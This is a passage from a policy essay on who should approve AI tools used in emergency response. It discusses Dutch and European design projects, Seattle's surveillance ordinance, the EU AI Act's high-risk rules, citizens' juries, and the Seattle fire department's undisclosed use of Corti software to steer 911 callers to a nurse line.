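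Dispatchers liked the idea of the new officer taking over some of their work, but some feared that this officer would talk directly to the commander and make them redundant. Mioch and colleagues acknowledge that participants found it hard to separate the effects of AIDA from those of the reorganisation, and that discussions drifted to other computer systems. The findings were preliminary, and nobody had yet used AIDA at a fire.

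Mioch (2025), in *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders*, counts nine sessions and 36 people. The four people missing from this count are two commanders and two dispatchers, the same mix as in the first session, so she may have left that session out because its scenario was different. If so, the new count omits the only session in which participants raised privacy. They argued about it heatedly because that version of AIDA was directly linked to staff monitoring.

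Mioch plans a framework for cooperation between responders and AI, based on three studies. In the first, which she was finishing in 2025, she identifies values and turns them into requirements. In the second, she will design ways for people and AI to share the work, first on paper and then in a mock-up that responders can try. In the third, she will develop ways to measure whether the cooperation respects those values.

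Her first requirements deal with dependence on AI. Staff must train extensively both with and without the system, and the system must explain its advice in a form that suits the user's task and role. The longer list from the first focus groups adds that humans must stay in control of operational decisions and that the service must settle who is accountable for each system it introduces. A service can check whether it has trained its staff, but "stay in control" does little more than restate the value, and an engineer couldn't tell from it what to put on the screen.

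### What earlier European projects changed

BRIDGE got further than the AIDA studies because responders could try its prototypes. The project was meant to let police, fire and ambulance services connect their separate systems during a large emergency. Social scientists first observed responders at work. They then ran workshops in which responders played through emergencies, first with paper models and later with more advanced prototypes.

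The team had expected questions about privacy and data protection, but responders also worried about information overload and about a shared picture of the emergency letting others follow their work in great detail. Disasters call for improvisation, but a responder who knows that a log records every decision may stick to standard procedure to protect himself, which could harm the people he is trying to rescue.

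*Ethically Aware IT Design for Emergency Response* (Liegl, Oliphant and Büscher, 2015) describes the "ethical requirements sessions" the team held after almost three years. Developers spoke for the system, and social scientists presented the concerns they had gathered from responders and others. When discussing who should control access to personal data, participants tended to pass the job to another part of the system or to its users. They also found that they meant opposite things by "transparent". Computer scientists used the word for software so smooth that users don't notice it, while the ethicists wanted users to see what the software was doing. The ethicists asked for a visual display of how the system allocated resources. Engineers objected that the system was supposed to run in the background, and that such a display would be impossible or too cluttered to help.

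CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists design features that came out of this collaboration. The most interesting is a set of annotations in the logistics software that let users inspect and adapt the rules behind its automated workflows, which gave the ethicists part of what they wanted. The list also includes logging, encryption, and protocols for storing and deleting personal data. But BRIDGE took its security technology from an earlier project, and data protection law would have required some of the rest anyway, so the ethics work was probably only partly responsible for these features.

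A workshop for another European project, SecInCoRe, had a more visible effect on the design. The project was designing a "common information space" for agencies in different countries. *Designing with Users* (Petersen, Büscher and colleagues, 2015) describes the workshop, which brought together 13 emergency experts and 12 project members. Each expert brought an object from a past disaster. One brought a map overlaid with photographs taken from an army helicopter during a flood. It had guided decisions about food and emergency bridges, but responders had struggled to share it. The groups re-enacted moments like this, then acted them out again as if they had the new system, and filmed the result.

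The experts had trouble working out what the "common information space" was, although they had heard all the technical terms before. The designers had already planned to organise information in a shared classification, and they now concluded that the system also had to help agencies translate between their different ways of describing and understanding an emergency. But some obstacles had little to do with software. One expert asked, "We can share, but do we want to?" A fire service that wanted to send its own rescue truck and keep control might not ask about a neighbouring service's truck, even if that one was closer.

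### From "the commander stays responsible" to a screen

A team could turn a broad promise into requirements it can test. Suppose two vehicles are on their way to a fire in central Rotterdam, and AIDA advises the commander to turn one back. The service has promised that the commander stays responsible. It can fairly hold her responsible only if she could judge the advice, was free to reject it, and can show afterwards what she knew. These three conditions are the norms, and the team can derive requirements from each.

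| Norm | What the tool must do | How the team can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The commander can judge the advice | Show both options, the main reasons for the advice, the number of similar past fires, and any report that contradicts it | Include bad advice in an exercise and count how often commanders notice |
| She is free to reject it | Keep both vehicles coming unless she turns one back, and let her reject the advice in one step without giving a reason | Compare the time it takes to accept and to reject |
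| She can account for her decision | Log the advice, the software version, what her screen showed, what she decided and when | Ask someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the decision from the log |

The first row resembles the advice on autonomy in IoF2020's guide for designers, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, which is that the system should always show the available options and their pros and cons. The second row matters most when the commander is busy. If she does nothing, the second vehicle keeps coming, so her silence can't weaken the response, but that vehicle stays unavailable for another emergency a little longer.

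In the Rotterdam scenario, the new officer agrees with AIDA's prediction before passing it on to the commander. The commander could mistake this for two independent opinions, when the officer may only have looked at the same prediction. The screen should therefore distinguish what AIDA predicted from what the officer checked separately.

The log in the third row would raise the fear that BRIDGE's responders expressed. The team might record decisions but not every movement or hesitation, and the service might let trainers and accident investigators read the log but keep it out of routine appraisals. For firefighters, a log that any manager could browse might be a value dam. The public might object just as strongly to having no log at all, which is a good reason to include someone in the design discussions who can speak for them.

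The commander might still accept the advice without reading the reasons, so meeting all these requirements would not prove that she was in control. Experiments on how people respond to alerts can examine this problem.

### Who is missing from the room

No members of the public took part in the AIDA sessions, and nobody there raised citizens' privacy, although AIDA would search drone footage for civilians. Mioch and colleagues suggest this may be because they didn't ask about effects on citizens. However, participants in the earlier focus groups did consider citizens, and still nobody mentioned fairness or discrimination. Fairness needs to be discussed when a tool learns from past incidents, because if a service used to send less help to some neighbourhoods, a tool trained on its records may recommend doing the same.

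Defenders of design with responders can point out that the participants cared about the public. The earlier groups said that people in distress need personal contact with a dispatcher, and several AIDA participants disliked sending fewer vehicles because it went against their sense of helping. Even so, a family waiting for help elsewhere might want AIDA to free a vehicle that the first fire doesn't need, and nobody in the sessions had the task of representing that family.

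Mioch and colleagues also plan sessions with citizens, and want to add values from sources such as the European Union's ethics guidelines. Using the guidelines would at least have put fairness on the list. The sessions with citizens seem more important, especially if they include people who have called for help, because a team can't learn from guidelines how it feels when a dispatcher doubts what you say.

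BRIDGE relied on social scientists to speak for victims and bystanders. Liegl and colleagues were uneasy about this and compared it to representative democracy, but victims had not chosen these representatives. Liegl and colleagues also asked whom the project had excluded, which is more candid than is usual in design projects. Asking this meets part of Friedman and colleagues' demand that designers account for absent groups, but it doesn't show what those groups would have said.

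Responders may also share assumptions that suit their service. Liegl and colleagues found that both responders and designers treated "saving lives" as an argument that overrode concerns such as privacy. At the SecInCoRe workshop, one expert feared becoming a target if the public learned that he had sacrificed someone's property for the greater good. His fear is understandable, but the property's owner has a reasonable claim to know. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of people on the margins. If only responders and developers negotiate over the log, they may well agree on one that reveals too little.

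Ethicists can challenge such assumptions, and BRIDGE gave this job to people with the time and funding to do it. Liegl and colleagues recommend a dedicated facilitator who brings the parties together and presses them on difficult issues. But a facilitator whose salary depends on the project has some of the same difficulties as a company's ethics board, and she may find it easier to question a feature than the project itself.

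Design teams also rarely decide not to build a tool. BRIDGE had European funding to develop emergency systems, and the Rotterdam region was already developing AIDA when the sessions began. The researchers asked participants how to increase AIDA's benefits and reduce its harms, a different question from whether the fire service should have it. Axon's board could at least end a review early if nobody could identify a meaningful benefit.

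The best reply is that a team can reject part of a tool without rejecting all of it. The AIDA sessions took place before the region had fixed the system's functions, when dropping one would have taken little work. Advice to send fewer vehicles than procedure requires is an obvious candidate for a value dam, because participants reacted so strongly to it. If the region kept that function without answering their objections, it would be hard to argue that the sessions gave responders much influence.

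Dropping AIDA altogether would probably require someone outside the project, such as a fire chief, a council or a citizen panel. The design team could help them decide by showing them every serious objection participants had raised, including those it had chosen not to act on.

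## The case for public approval through law, published assessments and citizen panels

Design teams seldom reject the tool they are building, so supporters of public approval want residents or their elected representatives to decide whether to use it. They would decide openly, before the software handles its first call.

Supporters' main argument is about consent. A caller can't opt out of an AI tool during an emergency, but residents can decide on its use together beforehand, through a council they can vote out. Some evidence suggests that people mind being unable to opt out. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes workshops in Amsterdam in 2023 where 30 residents discussed AI in the city. On video surveillance, participants focused on privacy and on being unable to opt out. In a related survey with 331 responses, the lawfulness of data collection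 did not seem to ease people's concerns. Openness, consent and trust in whoever held the data mattered more. Neither the workshops nor the survey dealt with emergencies, and people may object less to software that could save their lives.

Supporters can also argue that some settings that look technical affect who bears a risk. The imagined tool caught 84 of 100 cardiac arrests and raised 198 false alarms. If a lower alert threshold caught 90 arrests but raised 495 false alarms, the service would recognise six more arrests in exchange for 297 more false alarms, some of which might draw ambulances away from other patients. An engineer can calculate this trade-off, but engineering can't settle whether it is worth making. The people who might be helped or harmed by it are members of the public.

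Asking for approval also lets the public know about a tool. Seattle has used AI on 911 medical calls, and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington objected that callers might be dealing with a company's software without knowing it, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026). His colleague Jevan Hutson thought that "the governance needs to match the stakes" but did not oppose such tools outright.

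### How Seattle's surveillance ordinance works

A city council can get this power through a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires departments to get the council's approval before they acquire technology for watching people. The Seattle City Council adopted the city's current ordinance, *CB 118930*, in 2017. It replaced a law that covered only equipment such as drones and cameras. That law had proved poorly suited to software when the police acquired two tools for monitoring social media.

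The ordinance defines surveilling as observing or analysing what identifiable people do, in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice. A device or program counts as surveillance technology if this is its main purpose or what its makers designed it for. Price doesn't matter, so the council would have to vote even on a system as cheap as Monterey's if the law covered it. Borrowing a product or accepting it as a gift counts as acquiring it, so a free trial also needs approval.

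The mayor's administration decides whether a tool meets the definition. Officials must record each decision in writing, and must consider possible harm to disadvantaged groups and the chance that identifiable data will leave the city. Every quarter the chief technology officer sends the council a list of the technologies reviewed, with reasons, and the council can overrule any decision on it. The City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers reviews from April to June 2026 and commits the technology officer to telling the council about anything a department acquired outside the review process. Council members can therefore catch mistakes if someone reads the lists.

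A department that wants a surveillance technology must write an impact report. The report describes what the technology can do, including foreseeable uses beyond the proposed one, and states its purpose, full costs and any evidence of benefits. It sets rules for who may use the technology, how long the city keeps the data and who else may see them. It must also consider the effects on civil liberties, communities of colour and other marginalised groups, and include a plan to reduce any harm. The department holds at least one public meeting, preferably in an affected community and with notices in several languages, and answers comments in writing. A 2018 amendment added a review by a Community Surveillance Working Group and a statement from the technology officer, according to a later City of Seattle ordinance on licence plate readers.

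The council then votes. If it approves, the department may use the technology only as the report describes, and a material change of purpose needs another vote. An upgrade that materially adds to what the technology can observe needs a new report, but routine patches do not. The ordinance also calls for an inspector general to review the police each year and for the city auditor to review other departments. If a department breaks the rules, the technology officer must order it to stop. Someone injured by a serious breach can ask a court to enforce the law after giving the city 90 days' notice.

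The ordinance does not clearly cover emergency tools. It exempts information that people knowingly and voluntarily provide, such as personal details they submit to receive a city service, and a 911 call seems similar. But the caller may not know that software is analysing her words, and the patient she describes may be unconscious. The council can designate a call-analysis tool as surveillance technology at any time, and it could cite these points as justification.

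A more basic problem is that the definition focuses on watching people, when the worst error in triage is misjudging them. Software that misses heart attacks in callers with strong accents could do great harm, yet arguably fall outside the law if it stores no data. The ordinance also exempts technology that monitors only city employees at work, so it would not cover the sensor records of firefighters that worried the Dutch focus groups. A city that wants to require council approval for emergency AI would do better to define the tools by the decisions they influence, such as who gets an ambulance.

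### What approval has meant in practice

Council members need to understand a tool to vote on it meaningfully. Government Technology reported that two members delayed a vote on two transport technologies in 2019, partly because each report ran to 150 dense pages. The council president, Bruce Harrell, wanted findings that the public could understand more easily.

Public comments can also have no effect. Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher, had commented on Seattle's surveillance reports for years. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), she complained that the technology officer's letter to the council included none of the working group's recommendations, on the grounds that police policy or the impact reports already covered them. Only one council member raised the omission.

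The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* records that the council approved the final reports for all five of its groups of technologies. A register of adopted reports wouldn't show whether departments had dropped or softened proposals because they expected opposition, so these approvals don't prove that the council's review is a formality.

The council has used its power to attach conditions in its decisions on police cameras. The 2024 bill to approve the cameras also lifted a restriction on spending in the city budget, according to the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, so the council had apparently withheld money as well as permission. The council also required an evaluation of the pilot, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

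When the council later expanded the cameras, a speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington warned that other cities' systems were already helping to enforce immigration policy. Council members went ahead but added a 60-day pause as a safeguard, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*. In March 2026 they voted unanimously to pause data collection by cameras and plate readers for 60 days if the data could be used for civil immigration enforcement or threaten access to care, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle City Council Passes Bills Limiting Immigration Inquiries, Surveillance Use* (2026). Critics were able to object in public and probably helped to win this binding condition.

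### Europe's rules for emergency AI

In the European Union's AI Act, elected legislators and national governments have set conditions for whole categories of AI, so towns do not have to vote on each tool. The Act classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes this provision and notes that such tools remain legal within a specific framework.

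The European Commission published its reading of the high-risk categories in May 2026, in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its web page of examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services*, covers many of the tools that dispatch centres and commanders use. (112 is the European emergency number.)

| Tool | How the Commission classifies it |
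|---|---|
| Software that ranks 112 calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| An assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk, although it only supports the call-taker |
| Software that flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | High-risk, although the call-taker decides which to answer first |
| A system that recommends how to allocate crews to a wildfire | High-risk |
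| Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
| General forecasts of floods or wildfires | Outside the category |
| A commander's display of where casualties are and their body temperature | Within the category but exempt, because it only organises facts |

An advisory prompt can therefore make a tool high-risk even when a human has the final say. By the same reasoning, the two parts of Rotterdam's AIDA would probably be treated differently. Finding people in drone footage resembles the commander's display, while predicting how many vehicles a fire needs amounts to advice on dispatch.

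The distinction between transcription and high-risk systems looks hard to maintain, because a transcript with "not breathing" in bold could influence a dispatcher much as an alert would. A supplier might avoid the high-risk rules by selling a listening assistant as a transcription service, and a small change to what the screen shows could determine which rules apply.

The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up the amended Act in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Act's rules on human oversight, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The emergency service must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though they may not be able to do it in the middle of a call. The service must also tell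 people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Applying this rule to emergency calls would answer Calo's complaint, at least if callers hear or see the notice.

Before first using such a tool, a public service must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment sets out how, for how long and how often the service will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect and how it could harm them. It also explains who will oversee the tool and what the service will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The service sends the results to a national authority and puts a summary in an EU database.

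This is weaker than Seattle's procedure in that the service has to notify the authority but doesn't need its approval, and doesn't have to hold a public meeting. Outsiders don't normally inspect the product first either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that among the listed uses only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A company that sells call-triage software therefore checks its own compliance.

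The amendments also let a service reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but a privacy assessment is unlikely to reveal whether a tool misses heart attacks. Patients may benefit more from another change, which lets services process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. An ambulance service could use this power to check whether software fails some groups of callers more often, although the new provision doesn't require it to do so.

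### When the European duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies to emergency tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage. A triage tool that also makes diagnoses may instead come under the rules for medical devices, and its duties can then start as late as 2 August 2028.

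If a supplier puts a system on the market before the December 2027 date and doesn't significantly change its design, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties. The extra time covers every copy of the same model. If the first customer received a call-analysis tool in 2026, an ambulance service could therefore buy the same tool in 2029 and use it for more than a year before the duties applied.

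The EU's stated reasons for the delay include missing technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Delaying enforcement is reasonable while suppliers don't know how to meet their duties. But the postponement is no reason for emergency services to put off an impact assessment, since they can describe the risks a tool poses to callers without a European standard.

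### What US federal rules cover

Federal rules on "high-impact" AI in the United States cover the federal government's own use. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, required federal agencies to test such systems and assess their impact before using them. It could apply to software that helps a federal agency direct wildfire crews. It doesn't bind city and county dispatch centres, although a grant or contract could impose similar terms on them. For most 911 calls, any duty to seek public approval has to come from state or local law.

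### How a citizens' jury works

The public can take part through citizens' juries as well as elected councils. A citizens' jury is a small group of residents who study a question for several days and then make recommendations. The organisers usually invite people at randomly chosen addresses, then choose among those who accept so that the jury resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Paying the jurors helps to include people who couldn't otherwise take the time off.

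The jurors first learn the basics, then hear and question witnesses who disagree with each other. They discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, vote, and write down their recommendations and reasons. An ambulance service could ask a jury whether software should suggest which callers go to a nurse line, and on what conditions. Witnesses might include a dispatcher, the supplier, a statistician, and a patient whose call went wrong.

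In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered urgent diagnosis as part of a project on explaining AI decisions that involved the UK's data protection regulator. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. In four settings, including stroke diagnosis, jurors compared AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy to explanations in the two health settings, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. The juries predate today's AI, and the trade-off may have changed since. Still, their preference for accuracy in a medical emergency suggests that ordinary people, given the evidence, will not reflexively obstruct such tools.

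In autumn 2025, the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor ran a larger exercise, an online discussion about AI in public services. They posted invitations to 10,000 randomly selected Finns, and nearly 6,500 people took part. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's. Of those who voted on one statement, 96% wanted a right to know what information AI had collected about them, where it came from and where it was stored. The organisers turned the results into a rulebook for public AI services. It includes sample instructions for a language model, one of which is to prefer solutions in which a person remains the responsible decision-maker.

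Unlike jurors, voters in this discussion could respond to a statement without hearing witnesses or considering its drawbacks, and almost anyone will support a right to information when nobody mentions what it might displace. Sitra had also announced €50 million to speed up productivity gains in the public sector through data and AI, so it was not neutral about using the technology. The discussion is good evidence of what participants want from AI in general, but it doesn't show how many false alarms they would accept for an ambulance service to find another cardiac arrest.

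Fontes and Jansen's workshops in Amsterdam fell between these two formats. Participants used cards to set out the data, benefits and safeguards they would want for several city systems, and could revise their survey answers during the session. Across the project, people found public health and safety better reasons for using AI than efficiency or convenience. An emergency service might therefore find it harder to win support for a tool that saves staff time than for one that gets help to patients sooner, even if both use the same software.

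### Delay, secrecy, expertise and pressure groups

Public approval takes time. If a tool helps recognise more cardiac arrests, people may die while the council waits for a report and a public meeting. Supporters can answer that delay does this harm only if the tool works, which suppliers often haven't shown. In the randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts, dispatchers with the software did not do significantly better than those without it, so delaying that tool by a few months might have done very little harm. A tool with strong trial results would deserve a faster decision.

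Laws can also allow for urgent cases. Seattle's ordinance lets a department acquire surveillance technology without a vote if there is an imminent and serious risk of death or substantial injury and the department reasonably believes the technology will reduce that risk. The department must stop using it when the risk has passed, report what it did and get approval for any future use. The AI Act has a similar exception for police and civil protection authorities facing a specific and imminent threat to life. They can start using a high-risk system before it is authorised if they request authorisation during or promptly after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

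These exceptions suit a flood or a building collapse. But a dispatch centre deals with imminent threats to life every day, so it would never need approval if it could use the exceptions for ordinary calls. The requirement to stop when the danger has passed makes such routine use hard to justify, provided that someone checks compliance.

Publishing too much about a tool could show attackers which systems to target and callers which words bring an ambulance. A service can avoid most of this risk by publishing the tool's purpose, error rates and rules while showing exact settings only to an auditor. Seattle's law similarly lets a department leave identifying markings off visible devices if it explains why the markings would make the surveillance ineffective. Secrecy is harder to justify in emergency medicine than in policing because few patients are trying to evade detection.

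The public's lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. About a third of participants in Amsterdam didn't know the EU's main data protection law. In Finland, 92% of those who voted on the matter disagreed that political decision-makers knew enough about AI, which weakens the case for letting councils decide. However, a council can require an independent test of how often the AI misses emergencies, with a short summary, and then decide what rate to tolerate. Dispatchers and doctors know more about calls than residents do, but this doesn't entitle them to decide alone how to share the risk between patients.

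Public meetings attract people with strong views and time to attend, and suppliers can pay someone to go. Selecting a citizen jury at random makes it harder for critics or supporters of the tool to fill it with allies. The organisers can still influence the jury through the question they set and the witnesses they invite, so both groups should help choose the question and witnesses.

Officials may also hold a consultation mainly to make a decision look legitimate. Fontes and Jansen report that public participation in Amsterdam's AI policies often came late and served to consult people or legitimise the policies, but gave participants little influence. A council could guard against this by calling the jury before the service signs a contract, and by promising to answer each recommendation in writing before the council votes.

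## The case for leaving the decision to emergency services, and the Seattle 911 dispute

Fire chiefs and medical directors already decide which questions dispatchers ask, which answers require an ambulance immediately, and which callers can wait. Council votes and citizens' juries would give outsiders a share in these decisions. People who want emergency services to keep this authority see an AI prompt as another change to dispatch procedures, and think the officials responsible for those procedures should judge it. Seattle's fire department took roughly this approach with software from Corti, a Danish company, and has had to defend its decision publicly since June 2026.

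### Why services want to decide for themselves

Emergency services first point to their limited resources. Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee, "We only have so many units in the station," and said calls were rising rapidly, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026).

When almost every ambulance is busy, a small fall in demand can make waits much shorter. Suppose a town has ten ambulances, each call occupies one for an average of an hour, and calls come in at random and are answered in order. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 minutes at nine calls an hour and 12 minutes at eight. Passing one caller in nine to a nurse would cut the wait for everyone else by more than two-thirds. If the nurses still sent an ambulance to six in ten of those callers, the wait would fall only to 24 minutes. Real services take urgent calls first,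 so patients who seem less ill wait longest, but some of them turn out to be very ill.

On this view, spending a year on reports and public meetings means that patients wait longer during that year, and those harmed by the delay are hard to identify. For example, someone who dies while the nearest ambulance is taking a person with a sore throat to hospital won't appear in any review of AI.

Emergency services can also argue that they are already supervised. A physician approves the protocols, dispatchers train on them, and supervisors audit recorded calls. These checks go on all year, whereas Axon's ethics board was to meet twice a year. The people who do them also know things that outsiders would have to learn, such as that a caller who insists he is fine but can't finish a sentence may need help quickly.

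But services designed these checks for people following a protocol. An audit can confirm that a dispatcher asked every question without showing whether the patient was safe with a nurse. To know that, someone has to find out what happened after the transfer.

### A council run by the profession

Emergency physicians have proposed a way to pool their expertise without handing decisions to outsiders. Dash, Macalalad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, set out the views of a task force of the American College of Emergency Physicians, whose board endorsed them in 2025. They want clinicians to vet every tool in three stages:

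1. Examine the supplier and the problem. Does the tool address a real need, does the team include someone who has worked in an emergency department, and does the company have enough money to last?
2. Examine the tool's clinical value, cost, ethics and technology, including signs of bias and the views of patients and underrepresented communities.
3. Plan the launch with the staff, then measure the tool's effects and keep monitoring it.

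A tool that fails one stage goes no further until someone fixes the problem. For high-risk tools, Dash and colleagues suggest a silent trial, in which the software runs on live cases but staff can't see its advice. The department can then compare that advice with what happened to the patients before anyone acts on it.

Dash and colleagues also propose a national Emergency Medicine AI Advisory Council of volunteers from physicians' organisations and other stakeholders. It would publish shared definitions, toolkits and a framework for evaluating products, and oversee pilot sites ranging from teaching hospitals to small rural ones. Its advice would be nonbinding. They argue that if emergency physicians don't lead, regulators, insurers or large technology firms will impose requirements that "overlook bedside realities".

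The proposal is for hospital emergency departments, but dispatch centres could use much of it. Few dispatch centres can afford a statistician, and with a shared evaluation they wouldn't have to rely on the supplier's figures. However, the three stages are based on the task force's judgement rather than on a comparison of departments that did and didn't use them.

The plan is a rather weak form of self-regulation. The organisations it names for the council represent physicians, and it doesn't reserve places for patients or dispatchers. The council could publish advice about silent trials, but a department could ignore it without having to explain why. Axon's board had no veto either, but it advised a single company, which its members could embarrass by resigning.

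### The 2019 agreement and memo

Corti began listening to Seattle's 911 calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect signs of cardiac arrest. In 2019 it signed a data-sharing agreement with the fire department. The agreement described an application that would "analyze voices, listen for intonation" and train itself on real calls, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, a Seattle Times investigation (Beekman, 2026).

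In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls would pose equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She knew of research showing that AI can perpetuate or worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender, and feared that such bias would affect life-or-death decisions. Her memo also covered accents and disabilities, and recommended ways to reduce the risks, including a plan for sharing details with the public.

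Her concern applied to this technology in particular because, as Scoggins later explained, the software responds to the pace and tone of a caller's speech as well as the words. A stroke can slur someone's speech, a stammer or an unfamiliar language can slow it, and some people sound calm when they are terrified. Software trained mainly on other kinds of callers could misjudge all of them. That was a good reason to test Corti's software on such callers before using it, though it doesn't show that the software misjudged them.

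Around that time the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that the department at first used the AI only to audit completed calls. Staff could review just a small percentage of medical calls, and the AI could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. This is the easiest of Seattle's uses of the software to defend, because an audit error might be unfair to a dispatcher but couldn't delay an ambulance for a patient whose call was already over.

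Corti spoke more openly than the department. It announced in 2021 that Seattle had launched the company's triage product, and its chief executive has written that AI has provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019. Lombard says the department did not start using AI during live calls until later, and then only for the nurse line.

### The nurse line and Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

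Seattle began transferring some callers to a nurse line in 2022. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line from a call centre in Texas. A nurse can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The department hoped this would leave more ambulances for serious emergencies.

At the same time, the department changed AMR's contract, which got much less attention. Previously, AMR's ambulances generally had to arrive within an hour, and the company had been accumulating penalties for lateness. The new terms exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from the time limits, and the city stopped tracking them. According to Beekman's *Seattle patient's 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems*, nurses ordered more than 4,600 ambulances in 2025, for most of the patients they assessed, so a transfer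 to a nurse usually didn't save an ambulance trip. Transfers still gave AMR more freedom to serve urgent patients first, but they also protected the company from penalties when patients waited for hours.

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022 and reached the nurse line, where a nurse recommended that she get care within four hours. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 back several times, and her estate alleges that she died without receiving care. The city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear exactly when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026.

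According to the department, the live prompts began in December 2023, so they could not have sent Hogan to the nurse line. Some accounts have conflated the two stories. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the software to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". Hogan's case is evidence about the nurse line and the ambulance contract, but it matters to the AI dispute because the prompts later steered more callers into the same arrangement, which still had no time limits.

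Other services have run nurse lines with more safeguards. In Vancouver, Washington, which also uses AMR, the usual time limits apply when a nurse orders an ambulance, and AMR can face penalties for delays. In Washington, D.C., nurses pass patients back to 911 when they need an ambulance, and the city requires AMR's parent company to place a nurse in the 911 centre. Fort Worth, Texas, built its own nurse line and automatically upgraded its response if a patient kept calling back or an ambulance was unexpectedly late. Hogan did call back, but Seattle had no such trigger. The fire department said it couldn't afford to build a nurse line like Fort Worth's, which is a fair reason for not building one but a less persuasive reason for not recording waiting times.

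Seattle's elected officials had little part in the contract change. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022, supported the nurse line but didn't know the city would stop tracking these waits, according to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*. She said she would have objected. Tim Burgess, then deputy mayor, also said he hadn't known about the change and called it a mistake. The fire department said long-term "blanket" contracts like AMR's don't normally need council approval. The city signed a new five-year contract in September 2025 and kept the exemption.

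### Live prompts from December 2023

Since December 2023, Corti's AI has listened to every 911 medical call. When it rates a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Lombard says dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring these advisory prompts. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates thinks this is important because dispatchers with an incentive to agree with the AI would no longer be making the decision themselves.

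In 2024 a Corti news release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. When Beekman asked about this figure two years later, the department corrected it to 32%. Corti's spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show how much of the rise the prompts caused. Scoggins has said that call loads are rising, which would increase transfers even without AI. More importantly, the number of transfers doesn't show whether the extra 320 callers all had minor problems and were better off talking to a nurse, or whether some needed an ambulance.

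The department's more specific aim was to make dispatchers more consistent. Some used the nurse line more than others, so a caller's treatment depended partly on who answered. Sayre hoped the prompts would even out these differences, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they hadn't. One possible reason is that dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed the prompts while sceptical colleagues ignored them. That would support the department's claim that dispatchers were using their own judgement, but it would also mean that the tool had failed to make them more consistent.

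Sayre still said, according to the symposium's report, "We have now validated that this AI system can work," and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. His results don't support that step, because the prompts had missed their stated aim and in May 2026 the department still had no metrics to share on whether callers were better or worse off. Trying a tool on minor complaints before serious ones makes sense only if the service learns from the minor ones how often the tool is wrong.

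In 2025 the department gave tours and demonstrations to interested visitors from the US Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan. Dash and colleagues would count adoption by similar institutions in a product's favour, but Seattle shows why this is risky. A visiting chief would have seen a respected department using the software on every medical call, and might not have asked for outcome data, which Seattle didn't have.

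### Disclosure in June 2026

In late May 2026, after two months of questions from The Seattle Times, the department confirmed that it was using AI on live calls without telling callers and without any public review. The newspaper published Beekman's report on 14 June. The department was paying Corti about $260,000 a year but couldn't provide a detailed account of the payments.

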